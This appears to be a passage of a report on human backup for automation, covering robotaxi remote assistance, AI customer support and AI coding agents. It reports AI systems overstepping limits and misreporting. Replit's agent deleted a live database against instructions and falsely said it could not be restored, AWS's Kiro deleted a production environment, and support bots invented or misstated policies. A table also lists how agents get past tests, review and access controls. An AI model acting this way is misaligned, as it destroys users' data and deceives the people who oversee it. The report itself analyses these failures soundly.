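Waymo has had wider trouble with school buses. It recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could slow or stop for a stopped bus and then pass it. In November 2026, federal regulators opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A car that stops and then goes might be following an agent's advice or its own software, and regulators will have to find out which before anyone can say whether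 the software or the backup is at fault.

### Ratios and targets in China

Chinese operators tell investors more than American operators do about how many cars each remote worker supports, partly because they present the ratio as a saving. WeRide cut the total cost of owning and running its Chinese robotaxis by about 38% in 2025. The AV Market Strategist attributes the cut mainly to cheaper parts and a rise in the number of cars per remote worker.

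WeRide had 1,125 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and told investors to expect about 2,600 by the end of 2026. Its fleet had passed 1,800 by the end of July, according to 虎嗅. At 40 vehicles per assistant, 2,600 cars would need 65 assistants on duty. At three vehicles per assistant, WeRide's roughly 200 cars in the Middle East would need about as many.

WeRide and Uber plan to add at least 1,000 cars in the region by 2027. With 1,200 cars, WeRide would need 400 assistants on duty at the old ratio of three cars per assistant, and 120 at its target of ten. The expansion will cost far less if the ratio improves on schedule. If the software still needs more help in 2027, managers will have to choose between hiring hundreds of people and assigning more cars to each current assistant.

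On WeRide's earnings call in March 2026, chief executive Tony Han told investors that a firm with ten cars and "a safety driver behind the steering wheel" could not call itself a robotaxi company. He said it needed at least 50 driverless cars in a city of a million people. Han was addressing the claims of new competitors, and his standard makes some sense, since a car with a driver proves little about driverless service. But under that standard, a young company does not count until it has removed its safety monitors.

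Pony.ai's target is 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026, which left it more than 700 to add in the last three months of the year. Its insurance costs provide some outside evidence of safety. When the company renewed its insurance, the premium per car fell by 19%, to about 40% of the premium for a human-driven taxi, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Insurers lose money if they misjudge crashes, so their prices are better evidence than a company's own assurances. But premiums mostly reflect injuries and damage. An insurer pays little or nothing when a stopped car holds up an ambulance, so a low premium is weaker evidence that Pony.ai has enough people for a citywide breakdown.

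虎嗅 lists a fall in support staff among the signs that would show whether Pony.ai's growth can last. Investors who follow that advice will treat a smaller human backup as good news.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had its largest operation in Wuhan, with more than 1,000 cars. Caixin Global (2026) reports that cars began stopping in the middle of the city's roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. A traffic officer said at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped on elevated roads, trapping their passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police said nobody was hurt, although other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

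Passengers could open the doors of the stalled robotaxis, but getting out on fast roads was dangerous. One man, stuck on the Third Ring Road with lorries passing on both sides, filmed the car's help line repeatedly disconnecting him, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. 凤凰网 reports that a passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service by telephone, and that the rescue team still did not come. When another passenger pressed the emergency button, someone answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund.

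According to a July commentary on 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered their minimal risk strategy, and they stopped where they were. Police had given only a suspected system failure as the cause. Baidu had still not published an explanation by September, according to FintecDaily (2026).

If the commentary is right, Baidu's remote assistants could not reach the cars at all during the Wuhan stoppage, whereas Waymo's agents in the San Francisco blackout could reach theirs but had too many requests. More remote assistants therefore could not have moved Baidu's cars. More phone staff and road crews would have helped the passengers, and software that could pull the cars over without a connection would have helped both passengers and other road users.

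Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles until July, as San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The suspension also affected Baidu's rivals, although the failure was not theirs. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly in the suburbs, after many of its cars had sat under covers in remote car parks for four months.

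In June, drafters completed a mandatory national standard that addresses this kind of failure. It requires the car's own system to choose a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. According to the July commentary, Baidu's managers had shifted their main goal from test mileage and permits to positive gross margins and a workable business model. That goal could make them cautious, since four idle months are expensive, but it could also tempt them to cut spare rescue crews.

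### Seven companies and one unanswered question

American operators disclosed much of what outsiders know about their remote staff only because Senator Markey asked. On 3 February 2026, he sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None of the seven gave a figure when he asked how often remote staff became involved, per mile or per trip, and how often their input changed the car's plan.

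| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way signal delay | Response on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | It varies |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Confidential, always changing and not comparable |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No figure, only shares by type of problem |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Details could harm security, privacy or business |
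| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Trade secret |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Trade secret, and not material |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Did not address the question |

Waymo gave the fullest reasons for not disclosing how often its cars request human help. It said the count would show competitors how its engineering was progressing and how it planned to expand. It also said the count would mislead the public, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility argued that companies count these sessions differently, so nobody could compare the results.

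The worry about misleading counts is reasonable, since a cautious car that often asks for help would look worse than a reckless one that doesn't. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, which would separate routine confirmations from real interventions. Waymo and May Mobility withheld that figure too. The companies did share trends that flattered them, such as Waymo's falling rate of requests and Motional's shrinking share of calls about obstacles.

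Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding a figure from the public than from a regulator. Aurora and Waymo had offered to talk further with the senator's staff, and Interiano proposed a briefing that would protect Aurora's proprietary information. A private briefing could satisfy a safety official but would not help investors interpret the ratios that companies publish.

The companies were more open in their replies about working conditions, which differ widely. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their tasks to someone else. No federal standard defines which arrangements are adequate, so each company has decided how long a person can do the job well.

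## What happened when companies told investors that AI would replace support staff?

In customer service, the customer is often the one who notices that the AI has failed and then has to get past the software to reach a person, whereas a stuck robotaxi usually sends its operator a request for help. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known case after it announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 support agents. A year later, its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, but the human backup changed much less than either statement suggests.

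### How a case reaches a person

An AI support agent is a language model connected to a company's help pages and customer records. When a customer writes in, the software looks up relevant passages and the customer's account, then drafts a reply. It may also be able to take actions such as changing an address or paying a refund up to a set limit.

Companies choose what triggers a handoff from the software to a person. The simplest trigger is a customer asking for a human. A company can also reserve certain topics, such as fraud, for people, or transfer the case after two failed attempts at the same question. Some systems transfer the case when they can't find a relevant help page. None of these triggers works reliably when the software gives a confident wrong answer and the customer believes it.

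The human agent may then see the whole conversation, the account and anything the software has already done. Some agents get only a summary, which may repeat the error if the model that misinterpreted the customer also wrote the summary.

How long a customer waits depends on the channel and how many agents are free. Customers who call or use live chat join a queue, while those who email may get an answer the next day. A company can shorten the queue by hiring more agents or by making the human option harder to find. The second method improves the waiting-time figures but leaves some customers without help.

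### Paying for silence

The containment rate has the same weakness because it counts customers who give up as well as those whose cases the software solves. Suppose 10,000 customers contact a company. The software solves 6,000 cases, 1,000 customers give up, and 3,000 reach a person, so the containment rate is 70%. If the company then hides the button for a human agent and another 1,000 customers give up, containment rises to 80%, although the software still solves 6,000 cases.

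Some vendors charge for each case their AI resolves, which can give them a financial interest in how many cases count as resolved. Intercom, an American software company, launched its support agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. It counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. The second group includes both satisfied customers and people who gave up.

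Suppose a case is stuck, and the software can either hand it to a person or try again. Let *p* be the chance that another attempt solves the problem, *q* the chance that the customer gives up, and *r* the price the vendor charges per resolution. If the vendor counts every customer who silently gives up as a resolution, another attempt earns it *r*(*p* + *q*) on average, and an immediate handoff earns it nothing. At a price of $1, with *p* at 10% and *q* at 30%, another attempt earns the vendor an average of 40 cents, 30 of which come from customers who give up.

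Vendors have tried to limit the incentive to keep cases away from human staff. Zendesk, another support software company, waits until a conversation has gone quiet, then uses a language model to judge whether the answer dealt with the request. Salesforce originally charged $2 per conversation for its agent, Agentforce, whatever the outcome, so it lost no revenue when the agent handed a customer to a person. But the company that buys the software still saves money on every case that never reaches its staff, so this pricing removes only the vendor's incentive.

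Counting repeat contacts is a better check, because customers with unsolved problems often come back. But the count leaves out customers who give up. A company can find them only by asking a sample of customers some days later whether their problem is solved.

### Klarna's 700 agents

The valuation of Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to as low as $6.7 billion in 2022, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg interview with Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. Klarna cut about 800 jobs in 2022, stopped hiring in October 2023, and was preparing to go public.

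In February 2024, Klarna announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to increase profit by $40 million that year, and Fortune (2024) quoted its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, promising "better returns for our investors".

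The claim moved other companies' share prices. Shares in Teleperformance, a call centre operator, fell sharply. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in Klarna, wrote in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that every company it talked to now wanted to know how to get "the Klarna customer support thing".

None of the 700 agents worked for Klarna. Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company bought customer service from outside suppliers and now needed just over 2,000 agents, down from about 3,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

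These figures show how far containment can overstate the saving in labour. The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats but replaced only 23% of the agents. The remaining 2,300 agents handled about 1.15 million chats a month, so each of their chats took more than six times as much work as one of the assistant's. The true ratio is probably lower, since some agents may also have answered calls and emails, but the assistant had clearly taken mostly the easy cases.

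If support staff answer the harder questions, an equally good assistant should get higher satisfaction scores than they do. Equal scores could therefore mean that the assistant would do worse on the same questions.

### What the prospectus added

By the time Klarna filed its prospectus in March 2025, its annual spending on customer service and operations had fallen from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to the newsletter Fintech Takes. The larger drop, $47 million in 2023, came before Klarna launched its AI assistant. An earlier AI tool that helped support agents work faster may have contributed a little, but most of that drop must have another explanation.

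The $37 million Klarna saved in 2024 is close to the $40 million it promised, so the forecast seems to have been about right. It was also a large sum for a company whose net profit that year was only $21 million, even with a $171 million gain from selling its checkout business. Klarna therefore had an ordinary financial reason to cut support, whereas robotaxi operators' last few remote workers cost too little to explain investors' interest in them.

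The prospectus also reported that the number of full-time employees had fallen from 5,527 to 3,422 in two years. Klarna attributed this partly to AI and expected further decreases, according to Banking Dive. That count had never included the support agents, and the hiring freeze mainly reduced other departments. The fall therefore did not measure what the assistant had replaced, though readers could easily have thought it did.

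Siemiatkowski's public claims went further than the filing. Fortune (2024) reports that he told the Financial Times in August 2024 that the company talked internally about having 2,000 employees, with no deadline. Fortune also reports that an AI-generated copy of him presented the quarterly results that autumn, to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. In *Klarna's AI Savings*, Wayt called the publicity part of a "broader AI rebrand" ahead of a possible share sale.

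### The reversal of 2025

Klarna paused its share sale in April 2025. In May, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising the work, and that this had lowered quality. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a human.

Many reports described this as Klarna giving up on AI support. The table separates what Klarna did from what it told people.

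| | 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's share of chats | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
| Option to speak to a human | Available | Available, and now a public promise |
| Human agents | A little over 2,000, outsourced | "A few thousand", outsourced, and two in a pilot |
| Hiring of employees | Frozen | Still frozen, except for freelance support agents |
| Chief executive on quality | On par with humans | Lower, because of the focus on cost |

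The main change in design was the pilot, in which people such as students would log in from home to answer customers. Siemiatkowski hoped that they would eventually replace the outsourced agents, so the plan mostly changed who did the human work. That may still have been an improvement, because a freelancer who already uses Klarna could know the product better than a call centre worker who serves several companies. The pilot had only two people, too few to test this.

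Klarna continued the rest of its automation plan. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still "AI-first", and March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski soon clarified that it was not retreating. In the Bloomberg interview, he said he expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. Asked when the cuts might speed up, he admitted to feeling "a bit like Elon Musk", always wanting to promise things for tomorrow that would take longer.

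How far quality fell is unclear. Klarna told investors in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that consumer satisfaction had not dropped after the launch. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. Both accounts could be true if most customers had simple questions, because a few badly handled disputes would barely change average satisfaction. Leggett also noted that the push for savings coincided with the planned share sale. The timing may suggest that the two were connected, but Klarna was also short of profit, which alone could explain the push.

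### Klarna as a listed company

Klarna's shares began trading in September 2025. In November, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant now did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. That was 22% more work than in early 2024, but Klarna's number of active users had risen by 32% in the past year alone. The assistant may therefore have handled more conversations without getting better at the hard ones.

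Klarna reported spending $53 million on customer service and operations in the same quarter, up from $44 million a year earlier. Spending per active user fell by about 9%, so the 20% increase in the total does not show that the assistant failed. But investors had heard in 2024 that this spending would fall, and by late 2025 it was rising again.

In its fourth-quarter 2025 results, Klarna told investors that headcount was 49% lower than three years earlier and that revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million. Revenue per employee leaves out outsourced agents. If 2,000 of them were still working for Klarna, counting them would reduce the figure to about $720,000. Investors who use this measure to judge how far a company has automated will favour companies that outsource their human backup.

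In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still named Klarna among the companies bringing people back. That description fits Klarna's freelance agents but not its own workforce. Klarna (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of about $1 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $65 million. On the same day, it opened a waiting list for a new "AI-assistant", which Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) describes as a personal assistant that finds and buys products. Klarna, which had promoted AI in 2024 as a way to spend less on support, was now promoting it as a way to sell more.

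### Salesforce and its 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, cut more deeply and reports that quality did not drop. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that the company's AI system, Agentforce, had by then handled about 1.5 million customer conversations. According to Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, human agents had handled about as many, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores.

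On those figures, the cut was roughly in proportion to the work the software had taken over. If 9,000 people had handled all three million conversations, each would have had about 330, while the 5,000 who remained had 300 each. Their cases were probably harder on average, so their workload may have risen, but there is no obvious sign in these figures that the human backup was understaffed.

A later Salesforce article reports that the software had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them, with satisfaction still matching that of human agents. That left about 960,000 unresolved. If human agents still held about as many conversations as the software, as Benioff had said earlier, AI was resolving only about a third of the total, so support would still need a large human staff.

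The account of what happened to the workers also became milder. Salesforce Ben, a website for people who work with the company's products, argued that Benioff had described a "rebalance" and that many staff had moved to sales and other departments. In its own article, Salesforce says it redeployed "hundreds" of support engineers and did not refill other roles. "Hundreds" means at most 999 people, about a quarter of the 4,000. The rest presumably left or lost their jobs, but Salesforce gives no breakdown.

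Salesforce is the strongest example here of a company that cut support staff and kept quality steady, as measured by customer satisfaction. But it sells Agentforce, and Benioff called the company "customer zero" for the product, so the result also serves as advertising. The scores compare how two groups of customers felt at one time, so they don't show whether service as a whole got better or worse after the cuts, or whether customers with the hardest problems waited longer.

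### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its phone lines. It had promoted the bot as a faster way for customers to get help, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff said calls were rising, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

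Even the bank's own figure hardly supported the decision. Spread over 45 workers, 2,000 calls a week is about 44 each. If a worker spends 30 hours a week on the phone, those calls would have to average 40 minutes to fill the time. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have replaced about 11 people. The bank may have had other reasons to think it could manage without the rest, but it never published them.

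Managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose its call volumes. In August, the bank admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. It apologised and told HRD that the roles "were not redundant" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The Market Online reports that the workers could stay or take a payment to leave, and that the bank began a review of its processes.

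The bot may well have answered 2,000 calls a week while total demand rose for some other reason. In that case, the bank's mistake was to count what the software did and overlook the work still reaching its staff. Any company that judges its staffing by containment could easily make the same mistake.

Investors probably had little to do with this decision, since 45 salaries make no visible difference to the profits of Australia's largest bank. The error came to light because employees saw the queues and their union could force the bank to answer before a tribunal. Klarna's outsourced agents worked for other companies, so a similar mistake at Klarna might have ended with a supplier quietly adding people, or with longer waits.

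### Wrong answers that never reached a person

In the cases so far, customers knew they needed help. In two others, the software gave a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty, so nothing triggered a handoff to a human.

In November 2022, after the death of Moffatt's grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund, but the airline refused.

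Moffatt then dealt with human staff for months. One representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund. So Air Canada had staff who could see the error but lacked either the authority or the will to correct it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be responsible for information from a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission." It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

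Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had a similar failure in April 2025. Some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When they emailed support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist. A faulty change to the login system had caused the logouts.

Customers might have assumed that Sam, Cursor's support bot, was human, so they had little reason to ask for a person. (Some companies have done the reverse, presenting an order-taking system as AI while people secretly ran it.) Users complained on Reddit and some cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, wrote there that Sam's answer was wrong. Cursor refunded the customer who had raised the problem and began to label AI replies to support emails. The label lets customers doubt an answer,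 but someone at the company still has to check what the bot tells them.

Neither case shows any influence from investors, but both show that competent support staff are not an effective backup for a bot's false answer if they never see it. A person who read a random sample of the bots' replies each day might have caught the invented policy sooner, without the company needing a larger team to answer customers.

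### How common are cuts and reversals?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies cut support staff. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had cut support staff because of AI. The true share may be higher, since leaders may prefer not to blame AI for job cuts and may not count outsourced workers. Still, the result suggests that most companies had added AI without removing many people, so there were few cuts to reverse.

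Customers are less satisfied than the companies' own scores imply. Qualtrics, which sells survey software, polled more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. A company that asks for a rating at the end of a chat mostly hears from customers who stayed, while a survey can also reach those who gave up.

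AI can also reduce the cost of support without replacing the agents. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents who received an AI tool that suggested replies. The agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average, with the least experienced gaining the most, and customers asked for a manager less often. An agent still handled every case and could reject a bad suggestion, though agents may stop checking suggestions that are usually right.

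If a company gave all its easy cases to software, new support agents would have only hard cases to learn on, so the company would risk the loss of practice that Bainbridge described in control rooms.

### Harm that nobody reports

A wrong answer from a support agent can leave less of a record than a robotaxi crash, which produces a damaged car, a police record and usually a report to a regulator. The customer may lose $20 and spend an hour on the phone. If 1% of the 2.3 million conversations in Klarna's first month had ended that way, the loss would have been $460,000, spread over 23,000 people, few of whom would have thought it worth a complaint. Moffatt's case is unusual mainly because Moffatt pursued about $650 for more than a year.

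A few customer problems are urgent, such as a stolen card, but most can wait for a human reply without anyone getting hurt. The pressure to keep spare staff is therefore weaker than it is with self-driving cars. Several governments have considered giving customers a legal right to reach a person.

The company may even gain when a customer gives up, because someone who cannot get through to dispute a late fee will often pay it. According to figures Fintech Takes drew from the prospectus, Klarna earned about $340 million in 2024 from a category made up mainly of reminder fees, more than the $203 million it spent on customer service and operations. Nothing suggests that Klarna made help hard to reach so that it could collect those fees. But an investor looking only at the accounts would see the fee revenue and the money saved by not answering customers.

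## Who checks the work of AI software engineers?

Software companies had ways of catching programmers' mistakes long before AI could write code, and most rely on a second person reviewing a change before customers use it. AI agents now write code much faster than people can read it, and some can act directly on live systems, where a mistake takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

### The usual chain of checks

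A programmer normally works on a separate copy of the code. When a change is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared version. Automated tests run, and another engineer reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. The company then releases it to a few users before everyone else. If errors rise, staff restore the previous version. Most engineers also aren't allowed to change the live system, called production, by hand.

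| Check | What it can catch | How a coding agent can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Faults that someone thought to test for | It writes the tests too, and builds the same misunderstanding into them |
| Review by an engineer | Faults in design, security or purpose | It produces so much code that the reviewer skims |
| Staged release | Faults that appear in use | It changes live data directly, which affects everyone at once |
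| Limited access to production | Careless or unauthorised changes | It uses an engineer's account, with all that engineer's permissions |
| Return to an earlier version | Damage from a bad release | It deletes the backups as well |

Tests and reviews only protect the code. An agent that runs a command on a live database changes no code, so there is no pull request to review. Only access limits or an approval step can stop the command.

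### Why people switch approvals off

Coding agents usually request permission before they edit a file or run a command. The user can allow the action once, allow every action of that kind, or turn the requests off. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the option that turns them off is called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The title comes from an employee's description of the job.

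If agents work for only 20% of a session, removing every wait would let them finish five times as fast. Skipping approvals would save less time, because agents also wait for new instructions or for someone to come back from a meeting. The time saved may not be worth much either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent costs little, but a person who approves requests without reading them provides no backup.

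A company can reduce the number of approval requests by letting agents read files and run tests freely, and requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo. People then have more reason to read each request. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and an agent may take a dangerous action that isn't on the list.

### What investors have heard

Cognition, an American start-up, introduced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". The company reported at launch that Devin had solved 13.86% of a sample of real programming problems without help, far more than earlier systems had. Investors valued Cognition at $2 billion the next month, well before Devin went on general sale. In September 2025, the company raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $10.2 billion.

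The early investors were paying for what Devin might become, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. But although the phrase "AI software engineer" suggests a replacement for human engineers, even the launch announcement described Devin as a teammate that could complete tasks for engineers to review.

Large companies have preferred to give investors a percentage. On Alphabet's October 2024 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. Such figures have the same weakness as the containment rate in customer service. They measure what the software produced but not the work people did to check it.

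Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, has since reported much higher figures. Its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, a figure headlined in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In June, the company had reported Claude's share as more than 80%, according to Fortune (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

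Anthropic told investors that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. It did not promise that engineers would disappear. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing by Mowshowitz (2026), identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to remove anything that slows its agents down, including human review.

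Saving on wages is not a plausible motive. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford many more reviewers. Outside shareholders also have little direct power to demand cuts, because the structure in the filing gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If investors influence how Anthropic reviews code, they probably do so by rewarding speed.

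### Forty-five times as much code

If the amount of code grows 45-fold and people spend the same time on review, each line gets 2.2% of the attention it got before. Suppose an engineer in 2024 added 100 lines a day and colleagues spent an hour reviewing them. Each line got 36 seconds. At 4,500 lines a day, the same hour allows 0.8 seconds per line.

Machines can check some of the lines without human help. If they check a share *m*, people have 4,500 × (1 − *m*) lines left to read.

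| Share that machines check alone | Lines left for people per day | Human time per line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,500 | 0.8 seconds |
| 50% | 2,250 | 1.6 seconds |
| 90% | 450 | 8 seconds |
| 97.8% | 100 | 36 seconds |

At the reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, a person takes 1.5 to 3 seconds to read a line, so without machine checking, an hour is too short to read the code even once. Reviewing every line to the 2024 standard would take 45 hours a day for each engineer, which is the work of between five and six full-time reviewers.

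This calculation probably overstates the problem, because not every line needs the same attention and agents produce a lot of repetitive code. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude can make a company-wide change of tens of thousands of lines in days. A reviewer may only need to understand the rule behind such a change and check some examples.

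Other measures of output have grown less. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, puts code per engineer at eight times its 2021–2025 level, which would leave 4.5 seconds to review each line in the example. Engineers who no longer type code can also spend longer reading it. If the hour of review became four hours, each of the 4,500 lines would get 3.2 seconds, enough for one careful reading but less than a tenth of the original time.

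The workforce study shows the same shortage in working hours. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, AI agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked, so an employee who only supervised would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the ratio in the research division was 19 to one, which would leave about three minutes.

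Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Many employees have turned to what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. A dashboard can show which agent is stuck, but not whether an agent has completed the wrong task.

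Anthropic warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that AI systems may act "with less human oversight" as they become more autonomous, and could cause harm at scale before anyone intervenes. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

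The warning about speed is consistent with the state of code review, where output has grown much faster than the hours people have to check it. But both warnings are as broad as risk factors usually are, and an investor can't learn from either one how much of Anthropic's code a person still reads, or how that share has changed.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it.

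Lemkin's instruction was only text in a conversation. The agent still had the access to delete the data and didn't need anyone's approval to do it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

Separating the databases is the better fix because it works even if the agent ignores or misunderstands an instruction. It also suits Replit's customers, many of whom cannot program. Their process never included review by an engineer, so they were the only human backup, and they may not have known what a given command would do.

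### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's account of the newspaper's report. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages involving AI tools were "small but entirely foreseeable".

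Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. When it made the mistake, the agent had its operator's permissions, which were wider than they should have been. The two-approval rule was in place, but nothing enforced it on the route the agent took.

Amazon published an unusually sharp reply, attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and saying the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The fault affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost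 of the newspaper's article.

Amazon is right that the permissions were a human mistake and that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same system. But most engineers would hesitate before deleting something customers were using. Gizmodo similarly notes that an AI agent made this error, although a person could have. Loose permissions that had done little harm while people held them became dangerous once an agent could use them.

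Amazon also had a commercial reason to blame the user. It sells coding agents to AWS customers and planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Amazon blamed the person nearest the controls, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. Its fix was more sensible than the argument over blame, because mandatory peer review for access to production protects the system whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

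### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after several failures on Amazon's shopping site. One took the site and app down for nearly six hours, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, another repost from the Financial Times. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" whose features included "Gen-AI assisted changes". Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that one contributing factor listed in the note was new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

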